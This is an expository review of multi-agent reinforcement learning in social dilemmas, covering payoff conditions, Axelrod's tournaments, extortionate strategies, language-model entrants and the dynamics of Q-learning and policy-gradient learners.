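# Multi-agent reinforcement learning in social dilemmas and the emergence of cooperation

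## Social dilemmas and how agents learn in them

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs called agents learn by trial and error at the same time in a shared environment. Researchers study such agents in social dilemmas partly to model how cooperation could arise among people and animals, and partly because artificial agents increasingly act for people whose interests conflict. Agents that pursue only their own reward often learn to act selfishly in these dilemmas. Much of the research is about what has to change for them to cooperate, and whether they keep cooperating with agents they did not train with.

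Psychologists and economists studied social dilemmas long before anyone trained learning agents on them. Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, defined them as situations in which each individual does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if all defect than if all cooperate. One of his examples comes from Eugene, Oregon, where the authorities asked residents to walk or cycle during pollution alerts. One car adds almost nothing to the smog, and a cyclist still breathes everyone else's exhaust, so each resident is better off driving. But all of them are worse off if everyone drives than if no one does.

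### Two players and four payoffs

The smallest social dilemma has two players, who choose at the same moment. To cooperate is to act for the common benefit at some cost to oneself; to defect is to take the private gain instead. Four payoffs describe the game. If both cooperate, each gets R (the reward). If both defect, each gets P (the punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count such a game as a social dilemma when the payoffs meet four conditions:

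1. R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S: a player prefers mutual cooperation to cooperating alone.
3. 2R > T + S: two steady cooperators earn more between them than two players who take turns exploiting each other.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both. The first is greed: defecting on a cooperator pays more than cooperating with one. The second is fear: defecting protects a player from being the only cooperator.

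Three games meet these conditions in three different ways. The payoffs below are those that Leibo and colleagues use.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | greed and fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | fear |

In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and the worst result comes when neither does. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either may hunt a hare instead for fear that the other will.

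The usual way to determine what a rational player should do in each game is to find its Nash equilibrium, which Mu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond*, define as a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. A player who alone leaves mutual cooperation raises their payoff from 3 to 4, while a player who alone leaves mutual defection lowers it from 1 to 0.

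The Stag Hunt has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the choice between them depends on trust. With the payoffs above, a player who expects the partner to cooperate with probability p earns 4p by cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) by defecting, so cooperating is better when p is above one half. In Chicken, cooperating is better only when p is below one half, and in each of the two equilibria without randomising, one player defects and the other cooperates. Both games also have an equilibrium in which each player cooperates half the time.

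These differences affect how significant it is when agents learn to cooperate. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in a Stag Hunt, so learners only need to find it and trust each other to cooperate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, cooperators always have an incentive to defect. Of the three games, only the Prisoner's Dilemma meets Dawes's definition of a social dilemma, which requires that defecting give a player a higher payoff whatever the others do.

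### Many players

Most real dilemmas involve more than two people, and they tend to take one of two forms. In a public goods dilemma, individuals pay for something that benefits everyone. Suppose four people each have ten coins and can put any number into a common fund, which doubles the coins and splits them equally among all four, whether or not they gave. Each coin given returns only half a coin to its giver. If everyone gives everything, each ends with 20 coins, and if nobody gives, each keeps 10. But a person who gives nothing while the other three give everything ends with 25, and a person who gives everything while the others give nothing ends with 5.

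A shared resource reverses the order, because the gain is private and the damage falls on everyone. The standard example is the common pasture in Garrett Hardin's 1968 article "The Tragedy of the Commons", for which Dawes supplies the arithmetic. Ten herdsmen each graze one bull on a pasture that supports ten bulls of 1,000 pounds. When one herdsman adds an eleventh, every bull reaches only 900 pounds. He now owns 1,800 pounds of cattle, a gain of 800, while the whole herd weighs 100 pounds less. The other herdsmen can reason the same way, and they keep adding animals until the pasture fails.

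*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses the Schelling diagram to show a dilemma with any number of players. The diagram plots a cooperator's payoff and a defector's payoff against the number of other cooperators. In the coin game, when k others give, a giver ends with 5k + 5 coins and a keeper with 5k + 10. The two lines are parallel, with the defector's always five coins higher, but a cooperator with three other cooperators gets 20 coins, while a defector with none gets only 10. Greed and fear also carry over to larger groups. Fear is a defector's advantage when few others cooperate, and greed is a defector's advantage when many do.

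### Repeated play

The analysis so far covers a single round, but people, animals and software agents often meet again, so a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player's partner cooperates until the first defection and defects ever after, and that each round is followed by another with probability one half. A player who always cooperates expects 3 points a round for an average of two rounds, or 6 in total. A player who always defects gets 4 in the first round and expects 1 more after that, or 5 in total. With these payoffs, cooperating earns more against this partner whenever the chance of another round is above one third. This reasoning fails if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so the threat of punishment no longer deters defection in the round before it either.

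Repeating a game makes cooperation possible but not certain. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player gains nothing by cooperating with a partner who will defect regardless. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* lists four kinds of symmetric equilibrium among players whose strategies depend only on the previous round: both cooperate, both defect, the two alternate, or both use "equalizers", which fix the partner's score whatever the partner does. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021) points out that many equilibria of repeated games are poor for everyone. For this reason, Macy and Flache (2002) argued in *Learning dynamics in social dilemmas* that the Nash equilibrium cannot precisely predict how repeated mixed-motive games (those in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict) will end, or explain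 how a population moves from one equilibrium to another. Which equilibrium the players reach depends on how they learn.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its environment, acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its policy. The policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. For example, "Cooperate with probability 0.9 if the partner cooperated last round, and otherwise with probability 0.2" is a complete policy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a visual game, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in an image and outputs a probability or a score for each possible move.

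The reward is the number the agent receives after each step. (It is different from the payoff R, though in a matrix game the payoffs serve as rewards.) The programmer decides what earns reward and can include things other than the game's own score. Dawes made a similar distinction for people, between the payoff a situation offers and the utility a person attaches to it. He wrote that few of us would take $500 with nothing for a friend over $498 for each of us. Programmers can build such concern for others into an agent by adding an intrinsic reward for something besides the game's score.

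The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one full run of the game. Agents learn to raise their expected return, so an action that lowers reward now can still be worthwhile if it raises later reward by more. A herdsman who leaves grass standing has less to sell this month but may have more to sell over the year.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, notes that γ can also stand for the probability that the game continues after the current move, which is the chance of another round in the calculation above. Leibo and colleagues set γ at 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value. At 0.9, it would keep almost none. The discount factor matters a great deal in social dilemmas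 because the temptation comes now and the benefit of cooperation comes later. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), a mathematical analysis, found that reinforcement learning can lead self-interested agents to cooperate when they value the future over the short-term temptation.

Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best. An agent that always repeats its best move so far may never discover a better one. A common method, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action with probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. Leibo and colleagues started with fully random actions (ε = 1) and lowered ε to 0.1 during training. In a social dilemma, exploration also affects the partner, because a random defection hurts the partner as much as a deliberate one, and the partner learns from it.

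Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a), for every state s and action a, of the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, with reward r and next state s′, the agent moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards a new one: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. For example, if the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best next value is 6, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, then the new estimate is 6.4 and Q(s, a) rises to 5.14. The method converges on the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks slowly enough. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network called a deep Q-network computes the estimates.

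Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without a table. The agent plays, records its actions and the returns that followed, and changes the policy's parameters so that actions with high returns become more likely. The direction of change is the average of Q(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in parameters that raises that probability fastest. The higher an action's value, the more strongly the update favours it. REINFORCE, actor-critic methods and PPO are all policy gradient methods.

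### Several learners in one world

The theory behind Q-learning assumes a single agent in a world whose rules stay fixed. Littman replaced this single-agent model with the Markov game, which has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and all players' actions, and a separate reward function for each player. A Markov game with one player is the ordinary single-agent problem, and one with a single state is a matrix game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The pasture is a Markov game in which the state is the amount of grass, and what the herdsmen do this season determines what they can do next season. Often each player sees only part of the state. A sequential social dilemma is, roughly, a Markov game in which cooperating and defecting are whole policies, with payoffs that satisfy the four conditions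 above.

The simplest way to train agents in a Markov game is independent learning, in which each agent maximises its own return and treats the others as part of the environment. But the others are learning too, so each agent's environment keeps changing. For example, when two independent Q-learners play the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first correctly estimates that defection is worth nearly 4 while its partner mostly cooperates. Once the partner also learns to defect, defection brings only 1. The estimate is now wrong even though the rules of the game haven't changed, and Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to converge.

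Researchers call this problem non-stationarity, and they disagree about how much it matters. Du and colleagues report that independent learners perform worse because they ignore it, though they also cite an argument that in growing populations the constant change can push agents out of bad habits. Leibo and colleagues deliberately accepted it because they wanted to see what social effects a given learning rule produces, and because real people also face others who keep adapting. They had each agent learn only from recent experience so that its estimates could keep up with changes in its partner's behavior.

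Self-play is training an agent against copies of itself or against the agents it learns alongside. It needs no human opponents and can produce strong players, but the resulting policy may work well only with the agents it trained with. In an early example, Littman trained a Q-learner for a million steps against another of identical design in a small soccer game on a four-by-five grid. The resulting policy won 99.5% of its games against a random player and 76.3% against a hand-written opponent. Littman then froze the policy and trained a challenger specifically to beat it, and the frozen policy did not win a single game. Its earlier win rates had not revealed this weakness. Part of the explanation is specific to soccer, where a predictable attack always has a perfect defence and Q-learning finds only predictable policies. The game was also purely competitive, unlike social dilemmas. Albrecht,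 Christianos and Schäfer's textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers independent learning, non-stationarity and self-play in detail.

Researchers have studied cooperation among such agents in several ways, each suited to different questions. They run tournaments between fixed strategies to see which score well against a given set of opponents. They use mathematical analysis to work out where a particular learning rule leads in games small enough to solve. Simulations place independent learners in richer worlds to show what they learn to do when, for example, food is scarce or a group shares one resource. Training experiments change the agents' rewards, partners or population to test whether the change produces cooperation that was absent without it. Researchers also pair trained agents with unfamiliar co-players to see whether they still cooperate. The newest experiments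 train language models on the same dilemmas to test whether any of these findings hold for systems that have already learned a great deal from human text.

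## Tournaments between fixed strategies

The oldest way to compare strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a round-robin tournament. People submit programs that read the history of a match and output the next move. Each program plays many rounds against every other program, and usually against a copy of itself, and the organiser adds up the points. The total measures how well a program does against that particular field of opponents. The programs stay fixed throughout, so no learning takes place. Cooperating also takes no skill, because a program only has to output "cooperate", whereas herdsmen who want to spare a pasture must work out who grazes where and when to stop.

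### Axelrod's two tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod organised the best-known tournaments. For the first, reported in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980), he recruited mainly experts in game theory. They submitted fourteen programs, and he added one that moved at random. Each match lasted 200 rounds, with payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so two programs that always cooperated would score 600 each and two that always defected would score 200 each.

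Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto won with the simplest entry, tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Tit for tat averaged 504 points a match, and the runner-up averaged 500.

A wider gap separated the top eight programs, which averaged at least 472 points, from the ninth, which averaged 401. The top eight were all what Axelrod called "nice", meaning that they were not the first to defect (except, for two of them, at the very end of a match). The ninth was not nice. Nice programs scored about 600 with one another, so their order depended on how they scored against the rest. Downing's entry made a particularly large difference. Tit for tat scored 597 against it, while Friedman's entry, a nice program that never cooperated again after its opponent defected once, scored 207.

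Axelrod then published the first results and asked for new entries. Sixty-two arrived from six countries, mostly from computer hobbyists, and Axelrod (1980) reported the results in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. This time the entrants did not know how long a match would last, so they could not plan a defection for the final round. Rapoport resubmitted tit for tat, which won again.

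*The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984), the book that made the tournaments famous, credits the success of tit for tat to four traits. It is nice, meaning it never defects first, which keeps it out of needless conflict. It retaliates at once, so a player who defects against it gains only briefly. It forgives as soon as the other player cooperates again. And it is clear, so the other player can work out that cooperation is the best reply. Tit for tat never outscores its partner in a match, because it defects only in answer to a defection. It won both tournaments by scoring nearly as well as its partners in matches where both scored well.

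Axelrod ran his second tournament only once, and with other random numbers another program could easily have won instead of tit for tat. The code for the first tournament is lost, but the Fortran programs submitted to the second survive. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got them to run on modern computers and repeated the tournament 25,000 times, since some entries choose moves partly at random. Tit for tat averaged 2.878 points a round and finished first in about 63% of the runs. An entry by Otto Borufsen, a more elaborate version of tit for tat with ways to break out of mutual retaliation, averaged 2.861 points and won about 31%. The original runner-up dropped to twelfth place. Knight and colleagues corrected a bug in its code, but they could not tell whether the bug had affected the result in 1980.

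### The field and the scoring rule

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, argued that tit for tat's success depended on choices Axelrod had never justified. (Amnon Rapoport is not the Rapoport who submitted tit for tat.) They used the scores from the first tournament to replay it with three groups of five programs, followed by a final between the group winners. Over all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, tit for tat won 11% of the time. The program that had originally come second won 30% of the time, and the one that had come sixth won 25%.

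Those two probably did so well because each beat tit for tat by 600 to 595, the result a program gets by cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two. Nice programs otherwise all score 600 against one another, so a few extra points decide the final. When Rapoport and colleagues had only the eight nice programs play one another, the sixth-placed program came first and tit for tat tied for last, but the totals in their table differ by about four points in 4,800. This is a fair objection to the first tournament, but it has less force against the second, where nobody knew which round was the last.

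They also ranked the programs by matches won, as most sports do. Tit for tat came last with no wins, and the program with the most wins was eleventh on points. I doubt this criterion suits a social dilemma. Over 200 rounds, a program that always defects beats tit for tat by 204 points to 199, and a ranking by wins would count that as better than the 600 points each that two copies of tit for tat earn against each other. Finally, they object to the payoffs, citing simulations by Kretz in which different payoff values produced different winners, although every set of values met the conditions for a Prisoner's Dilemma.

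A strategy's ranking depends on the other strategies entered as well as the rules. Many entrants in the second tournament knew that tit for tat had won the first, and they wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. The programs cooperated in 75% of all moves. Knight and colleagues tested how much tit for tat's success depended on these opponents by adding strategies from a modern library to the original 63. Among the original entries, tit for tat still won most often when they added up to four strategies, with between 61% and 85% of the wins. When they added all 209, the best original entry, Borufsen's, came sixteenth, and tit for tat ranked lower.

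### Errors and teams

Tit for tat does poorly against itself when players make mistakes, a weakness that Axelrod's error-free matches could not reveal. If two copies are cooperating and one defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, and they go on defecting in turn. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second mistake may restore cooperation or leave both defecting for 1 point each. The rule makes these two results equally likely, so over a long enough match, two copies that sometimes err spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes. They average 2.25 points, the same as two players who toss coins.

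Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1% chance that each move would be flipped. Cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit for tat dropped below Borufsen's program, which was now tenth. The new winner cooperated in 61% of its moves, slightly less than the average. They add that the comparison is unfair to the entrants, who would probably have written more forgiving programs if they had expected errors.

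A 2004 rerun included random errors and let each competitor submit several programs, for a total of 223. A team from the University of Southampton entered 60 programs that recognised one another by an agreed sequence of opening moves. When two of them met, one then cooperated for the rest of the match while the other defected and collected 5 points a round. The team's favoured programs took the first three places, and the ones it had sacrificed finished towards the bottom. The favoured programs won through this collusion, which the scoring rule allowed, and not because the team had found a better way to play unfamiliar opponents.

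### Extortionate strategies

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies that guarantee a player a larger share of the gains than its partner gets. They choose a probability of cooperating based only on which of the four possible outcomes occurred in the previous round. With Axelrod's payoffs, the strategy below enforces a three-to-one ratio in the gains. The last two columns give each player's points above the 1 point per round that mutual defection earns.

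| Last round (extorter, partner) | Chance that the extorter cooperates next | Extorter's surplus | Partner's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperated | 22/26 | 2 | 2 |
| extorter cooperated, partner defected | 13/26 | −1 | 4 |
| extorter defected, partner cooperated | 7/26 | 4 | −1 |
| both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a long match, the extorter must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back. It switches to defection with probability 4/26 after mutual cooperation and 13/26 after its partner exploits it. It switches to cooperation only after exploiting its partner, with probability 7/26. If a, b and c are the shares of rounds that end in these three outcomes, in that order, then 4a + 13b = 7c. The extorter's surplus minus three times its partner's is −4 when both cooperate, −13 when the partner exploits the extorter, 7 when the extorter exploits the partner, and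 0 when both defect. The average of this difference over the match is −4a − 13b + 7c, which is zero. So the extorter's average surplus is three times its partner's, whatever the partner does.

The partner can raise its own score only by raising the extorter's three times as much. Its best reply is to always cooperate, which gives it about 1.91 points a round and the extorter 3.73. Extortion can therefore score very highly against a learner that improves its own score step by step.

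In a tournament, however, the opponents do not adapt. Tit for tat ends a long match with almost the same score as its partner, so when an extorter enforces the three-to-one rule against it, both average about 1 point per round. Two extorters also hold each other to 1 point. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin entered strategies of this family in a small tournament in 2012, and a generous strategy from the family scored the most points. When the two players average less than the 3 points of mutual cooperation, the generous strategy falls short by twice as much as its partner. Knight and colleagues added the entries from that tournament to Axelrod's second field, where the generous strategy came first and tit for tat fourth. The other strategies of the family were scattered through the ranking.

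### Strategies trained to win

People wrote all of these strategies by hand, but Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) used a computer to search for strategies in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They chose several general forms of strategy, including a lookup table, a small neural network and a finite state machine (a set of internal states with a rule for moving between them). The most successful lookup table specified a move for each of the 64 combinations of the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two moves and the player's own last two moves.

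Harper and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm for most of these forms. It starts with 40 candidates, plays each against a large collection of opponents, keeps the ten that score best, and replaces the rest with altered and recombined copies. By default it repeats this for 500 generations. They call the method reinforcement learning because high-scoring behaviour becomes more common, but the finished strategies no longer learn when they enter a tournament.

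They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with 200 rounds a match. Trained strategies took the top eleven places, led by the lookup table at 2.955 points a round, and tit for tat never won. The leaders retaliated quickly and did not defect first, both traits Axelrod had praised, but they also exploited weaker opponents and were far from simple. Extortionate strategies and a program that always defects won most of their matches, but none of them ranked among the fifteen highest scorers.

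It is uncertain how much of this success would carry over to other opponents, because Harper and colleagues trained the strategies on many of the opponents they later faced. Later contests with learning agents keep some co-players out of training for this reason. In a tournament with a 5% chance of error per move, the winner was a program that a person had designed to cope with errors, followed by two strategies trained with errors. When Knight and colleagues combined the library with Axelrod's original entries, trained strategies still took eleven of the top sixteen places, although they had already trained against most of that field.

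### Language models as entrants

Unlike the earlier entrants, language models are not built for the game. A researcher describes the rules in words, supplies the history of the match and asks for a move. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered models against 240 classical strategies in matches that either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. They report that the models matched or outperformed the best classical strategies and were nice, quick to retaliate and generous. The instructions named the game, and the models' training text very likely included Axelrod's advice, so their play may partly repeat it.

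They also had opponents change strategy in the middle of a match. In their results table, the best model took 3.7 rounds on average to adjust and ten human participants took 5.4, but they write in the introduction that the models adapted more slowly than people. They also write that people cooperated more after the change, but the same table gives 62% for people and 67% for the model. Against an opponent that never changed strategy, the model cooperated in 81% of its moves and earned 4.25. If that figure is points per round, it is impossible, since such a player can average at most about 3.4. With so few participants and these contradictions, the experiment can't settle whether models or people notice a change in strategy sooner.

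In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play one another in every combination in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. All six always defected in games played once. Repeating the game brought some cooperation, as Axelrod would have expected, but much less when the co-players varied. It worked better to let players agree on payments that depended on what each of them did, or to let them hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew in advance.

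Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if the models that earned more became more common in the population. Under the arrangements that support cooperation, this selection made cooperation considerably more frequent. The selection changed only the models' shares of the population, and the individual models did not learn.

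## Mathematical analysis of learners in repeated games

The programs in a tournament never change, so tournaments cannot explain how a player comes to cooperate or defect. Mathematicians and economists have studied that question in games small enough that a few numbers describe a player's whole policy. They specify how a learning rule changes those numbers after each round, then work out where the numbers settle.

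### Why selfish learners drift towards defection

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, and suppose that two players cooperate with probabilities p and q. Player 1's expected payoff is the average over the four possible outcomes:

3pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 4(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 3q − p

The slope of this payoff in p is −1, whatever q is. A policy gradient learner moves p in the direction that raises its own payoff, so it lowers p at every step until p reaches zero. Player 2 does the same with q, and both end up with 1 point a round. If they had raised p and q together, each would have gained 3 points from the other's change for every point it lost from its own. But each learner controls only its own probability and treats the other's as part of its environment.

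In the Stag Hunt (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1) the same calculation gives a slope of 2q − 1. Learning raises p if the partner cooperates more than half the time and lowers it if the partner cooperates less. Two players who start at 0.6 end up always cooperating, and two who start at 0.4 end up always defecting. In Chicken the slope is 1 − 2q, so unless the players start with equal probabilities, one ends up always cooperating and the other always defecting.

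Under actual learning algorithms, a policy changes at a varying rate, because an agent rarely tries an action it has almost given up and so learns little about it. For actor-critic learners, *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* derives a rule in which the probability of an action changes at a rate proportional to that probability times the action's advantage over the policy's average return. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, p changes at a rate of −p(1 − p). If it starts near 1, it falls slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as it approaches zero.

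This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to model how a strategy's share of a population changes when individuals with higher payoffs have more offspring. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, trace the connection to a 1997 analysis by Börgers and Sarin of a learning model from 1973. The equation applies because an action's probability inside one learner behaves like a strategy's share of a population. Cooperators always earn one point less than defectors here, so cooperation disappears from both the population and the learner's policy.

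If neither policy depends on earlier rounds, repeating the game changes none of this, and the payoff in each round is still 1 + 3q − p.

### Replies to a partner who reciprocates

Suppose instead that the partner plays tit for tat. If the learner discounts later rounds by γ, it has three candidate replies:

- Always cooperating gives 3 in every round, a return of 3/(1 − γ).
- Always defecting gives 4 once and 1 ever after, a return of 4 + γ/(1 − γ).
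- Alternating, starting with a defection, gives 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, a return of 4/(1 − γ²).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 4 − 3γ, and at least as good as alternating when 3(1 + γ) ≥ 4. Both conditions simplify to γ ≥ 1/3, which is also the threshold against a partner who defects forever after a single defection.

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested whether Q-learners would find the best reply to tit for tat. With their payoffs of T = 0.5, R = 0.3, P = 0.1 and S = 0, the best reply is to defect when the discount factor γ is below 1/4, to alternate between defecting and cooperating when it is between 1/4 and 2/3, and to cooperate above that. Barto (1996), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks*, reports that an agent with a lookup table, which saw only each player's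 last move, learned the best reply in all 100 matches at each of 19 values of γ. Because tit for tat is a fixed strategy, the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem, which Q-learning solves.

When Sandholm and Crites paired two learners with a discount factor γ of 0.95, clear cooperation seldom emerged. Pairs with lookup tables cooperated most, but some fell into loops in which one player defected every other round while its partner kept cooperating. If either player used a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier rounds, the pair cooperated much less.

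Learners struggle to find the best reply to a reciprocating partner partly because no such partner exists when learning begins. If neither policy responds to the other's past moves, cooperating only lowers a player's payoff by a point, and a learner that never gains by cooperating has no incentive to start rewarding it in others.

Exploration does not easily end mutual defection. Suppose two Q-learners have settled on defection and each picks a random move in 10% of rounds, so that each cooperates 5% of the time. Exactly one of them then cooperates in 9.5% of rounds, and both do in 0.25%. A learner that tries cooperation will nearly always get 0 while its partner gets 4 for defecting, so most of these rounds make defection look better to both. Ending exploration early doesn't help either. Sandholm and Crites's learners tended to cooperate more under a slower schedule than under the standard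 one, in which exploration faded out after about 6,200 of the 300,000 rounds.

The partner's policy also changes while the learner is still adjusting to it. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* shows that two tit-for-tat players would not keep playing it, even though cooperating is a best reply to tit-for-tat. If player 2 defects once by accident and γ is above 1/3, player 1 earns more by continuing to cooperate than by retaliating. Player 1 therefore learns to cooperate unconditionally, and player 2 then does better by defecting.

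### Cooperation through lucky runs

Macy and Flache studied a simpler learner, which keeps a single probability of cooperating and no record of the past. It compares each payoff with a fixed aspiration level and becomes more likely to repeat the action if the payoff is above that level, and less likely if it is below. Izquierdo and colleagues rebuilt this model and examined it with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 and an aspiration level of 2, so mutual cooperation (3) satisfies both players and mutual defection (1) satisfies neither.

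With a learning rate of 0.5, each round of mutual cooperation moves both players' probabilities of cooperating a quarter of the way to 1. When one player defects against a cooperator, both probabilities halve, because the cooperator gets 0 points and becomes less likely to cooperate, while the defector gets 4 and becomes more likely to defect. On average, these changes move both players towards cooperating 37% of the time.

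Each round of mutual cooperation makes another more likely, and a run of them can last forever. If both players start with a 0.9 probability of cooperating, the chance that they cooperate in every round from the first is about 44%. If they start at 0.5, it is below 1%, but they can start a new run whenever one ends, so they always reach stable cooperation eventually. Macy and Flache called this stochastic collusion, and Flache and Macy (2002) found that Roth and Erev's well-known learning model also predicts it.

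The time this takes depends heavily on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.5, nearly every pair that Izquierdo and colleagues simulated was cooperating almost all the time after 512 rounds. At 1/16, the pairs were still cooperating only about 37% of the time after more than two million rounds. Slow learners need a much longer unbroken run to move away from 37%, and such runs are extremely rare. Eventual cooperation is mathematically guaranteed at both rates, but at the slower one it would take too long to observe in any experiment.

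Lasting cooperation also depends on players never making mistakes. When Izquierdo and colleagues made each player choose the wrong action once in a thousand rounds, cooperation kept breaking down and, at low learning rates, took a long time to recover. If players have an aspiration level of only 0.5 points, mutual defection satisfies them too. Without mistakes, both outcomes are then stable, and pairs that start with a 0.9 probability of cooperating end in cooperation about 70% of the time. With occasional mistakes, the simulations suggest that only mutual defection lasts, because one mistaken defection can disrupt cooperation, while a player who cooperates by mistake earns 0 and is pushed back towards defecting.

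### A proof of cooperation between Q-learners

In 2010, Wunder, Littman and Babes classified the dynamics of epsilon-greedy Q-learners in small games. When such learners have no memory of the previous round, the Prisoner's Dilemma has no equilibrium in which cooperation has the higher estimated value, but the learners can still cooperate most of the time. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* analyses two identical learners whose estimates for the two actions stay almost equal. When defection has the slightly higher estimate, both defect and that estimate soon falls. When cooperation has the higher estimate, they rarely try defection and are slow to discover its higher payoff. With the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, this pattern can persist if the exploration rate is below about 0.42 and the starting estimates are high enough. With more exploration, the pattern ends because the learners try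 defection often enough to discover that it is the better action.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave the learners a memory of one round, so each has a separate estimate for each action after each of the four possible outcomes. Three symmetric policies can then be stable. One always defects. Another, grim trigger, cooperates until either player defects and then always defects. The third is Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its move after a payoff of 3 or 4 and changes it after 0 or 1. It therefore cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects otherwise.

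Pavlov punishes a defector for exactly one round. A player who defects during mutual cooperation gets 4 instead of 3, then 1 instead of 3 in the next round, when both defect. Both then return to cooperation. The gain of 1 is smaller than the discounted loss, 2γ, if γ > 1/2. In general, deterring this defection requires γ > (T − R)/(R − P).

Bertrand and colleagues proved that the learners can move from always defecting to Pavlov if their initial estimates are optimistic, meaning higher than experience will justify. The simplest case has no exploration. Suppose γ is 0.6 and the table values defecting at 5 and cooperating at 4 after mutual defection, and defecting at 7 and cooperating at 6 after mutual cooperation.

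1. Both players defect and earn 1 a round. The value of defecting after mutual defection falls from 5 towards 2.5, which is what endless mutual defection is worth. Once it drops below 4, both players switch to cooperating after mutual defection.
2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two outcomes. The value of that defection falls from 7 towards 4.375. Once it drops below 6, they cooperate after mutual cooperation too.
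3. Now they cooperate in every round, and the value of doing so rises from 6 towards 7.5. Nothing they experience gives them a reason to change.

The outcome depends on the starting values. If the initial value of cooperating after mutual defection had been 2 instead of 4, the players would have defected forever.

The two players in this proof also share one table. They start from mutual defection and, without exploration, always make the same move as each other, so neither defects against a cooperator and the temptation payoff never enters the calculation. This makes the result much weaker than it first appears. With exploration, one-sided defections do occur, and the theorem shows that players will very probably reach either Pavlov or the alternating policy of the second step if their learning and exploration rates are small enough. In simulations of 2,000 rounds, no run reached cooperation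 when the exploration rate was 0.2.

The proof requires both learners to share one table, which Bertrand and colleagues call the major limitation of their analysis. They cite simulations in which two learners with separate tables moved between several strategies but played Pavlov most of the time, so cooperation probably doesn't depend on sharing a table.

### When cooperation is stable, and when learners reach it

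*Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) splits the problem of learning to cooperate into three parts. First, cooperation has to be stable, which for Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift) requires a low exploration rate and a high discount factor. Second, learners have to reach that equilibrium rather than another, which is more likely when more starting points lead to Pavlov. Third, they have to learn from noisy information, because chance variation in their experience can move them out of defection.

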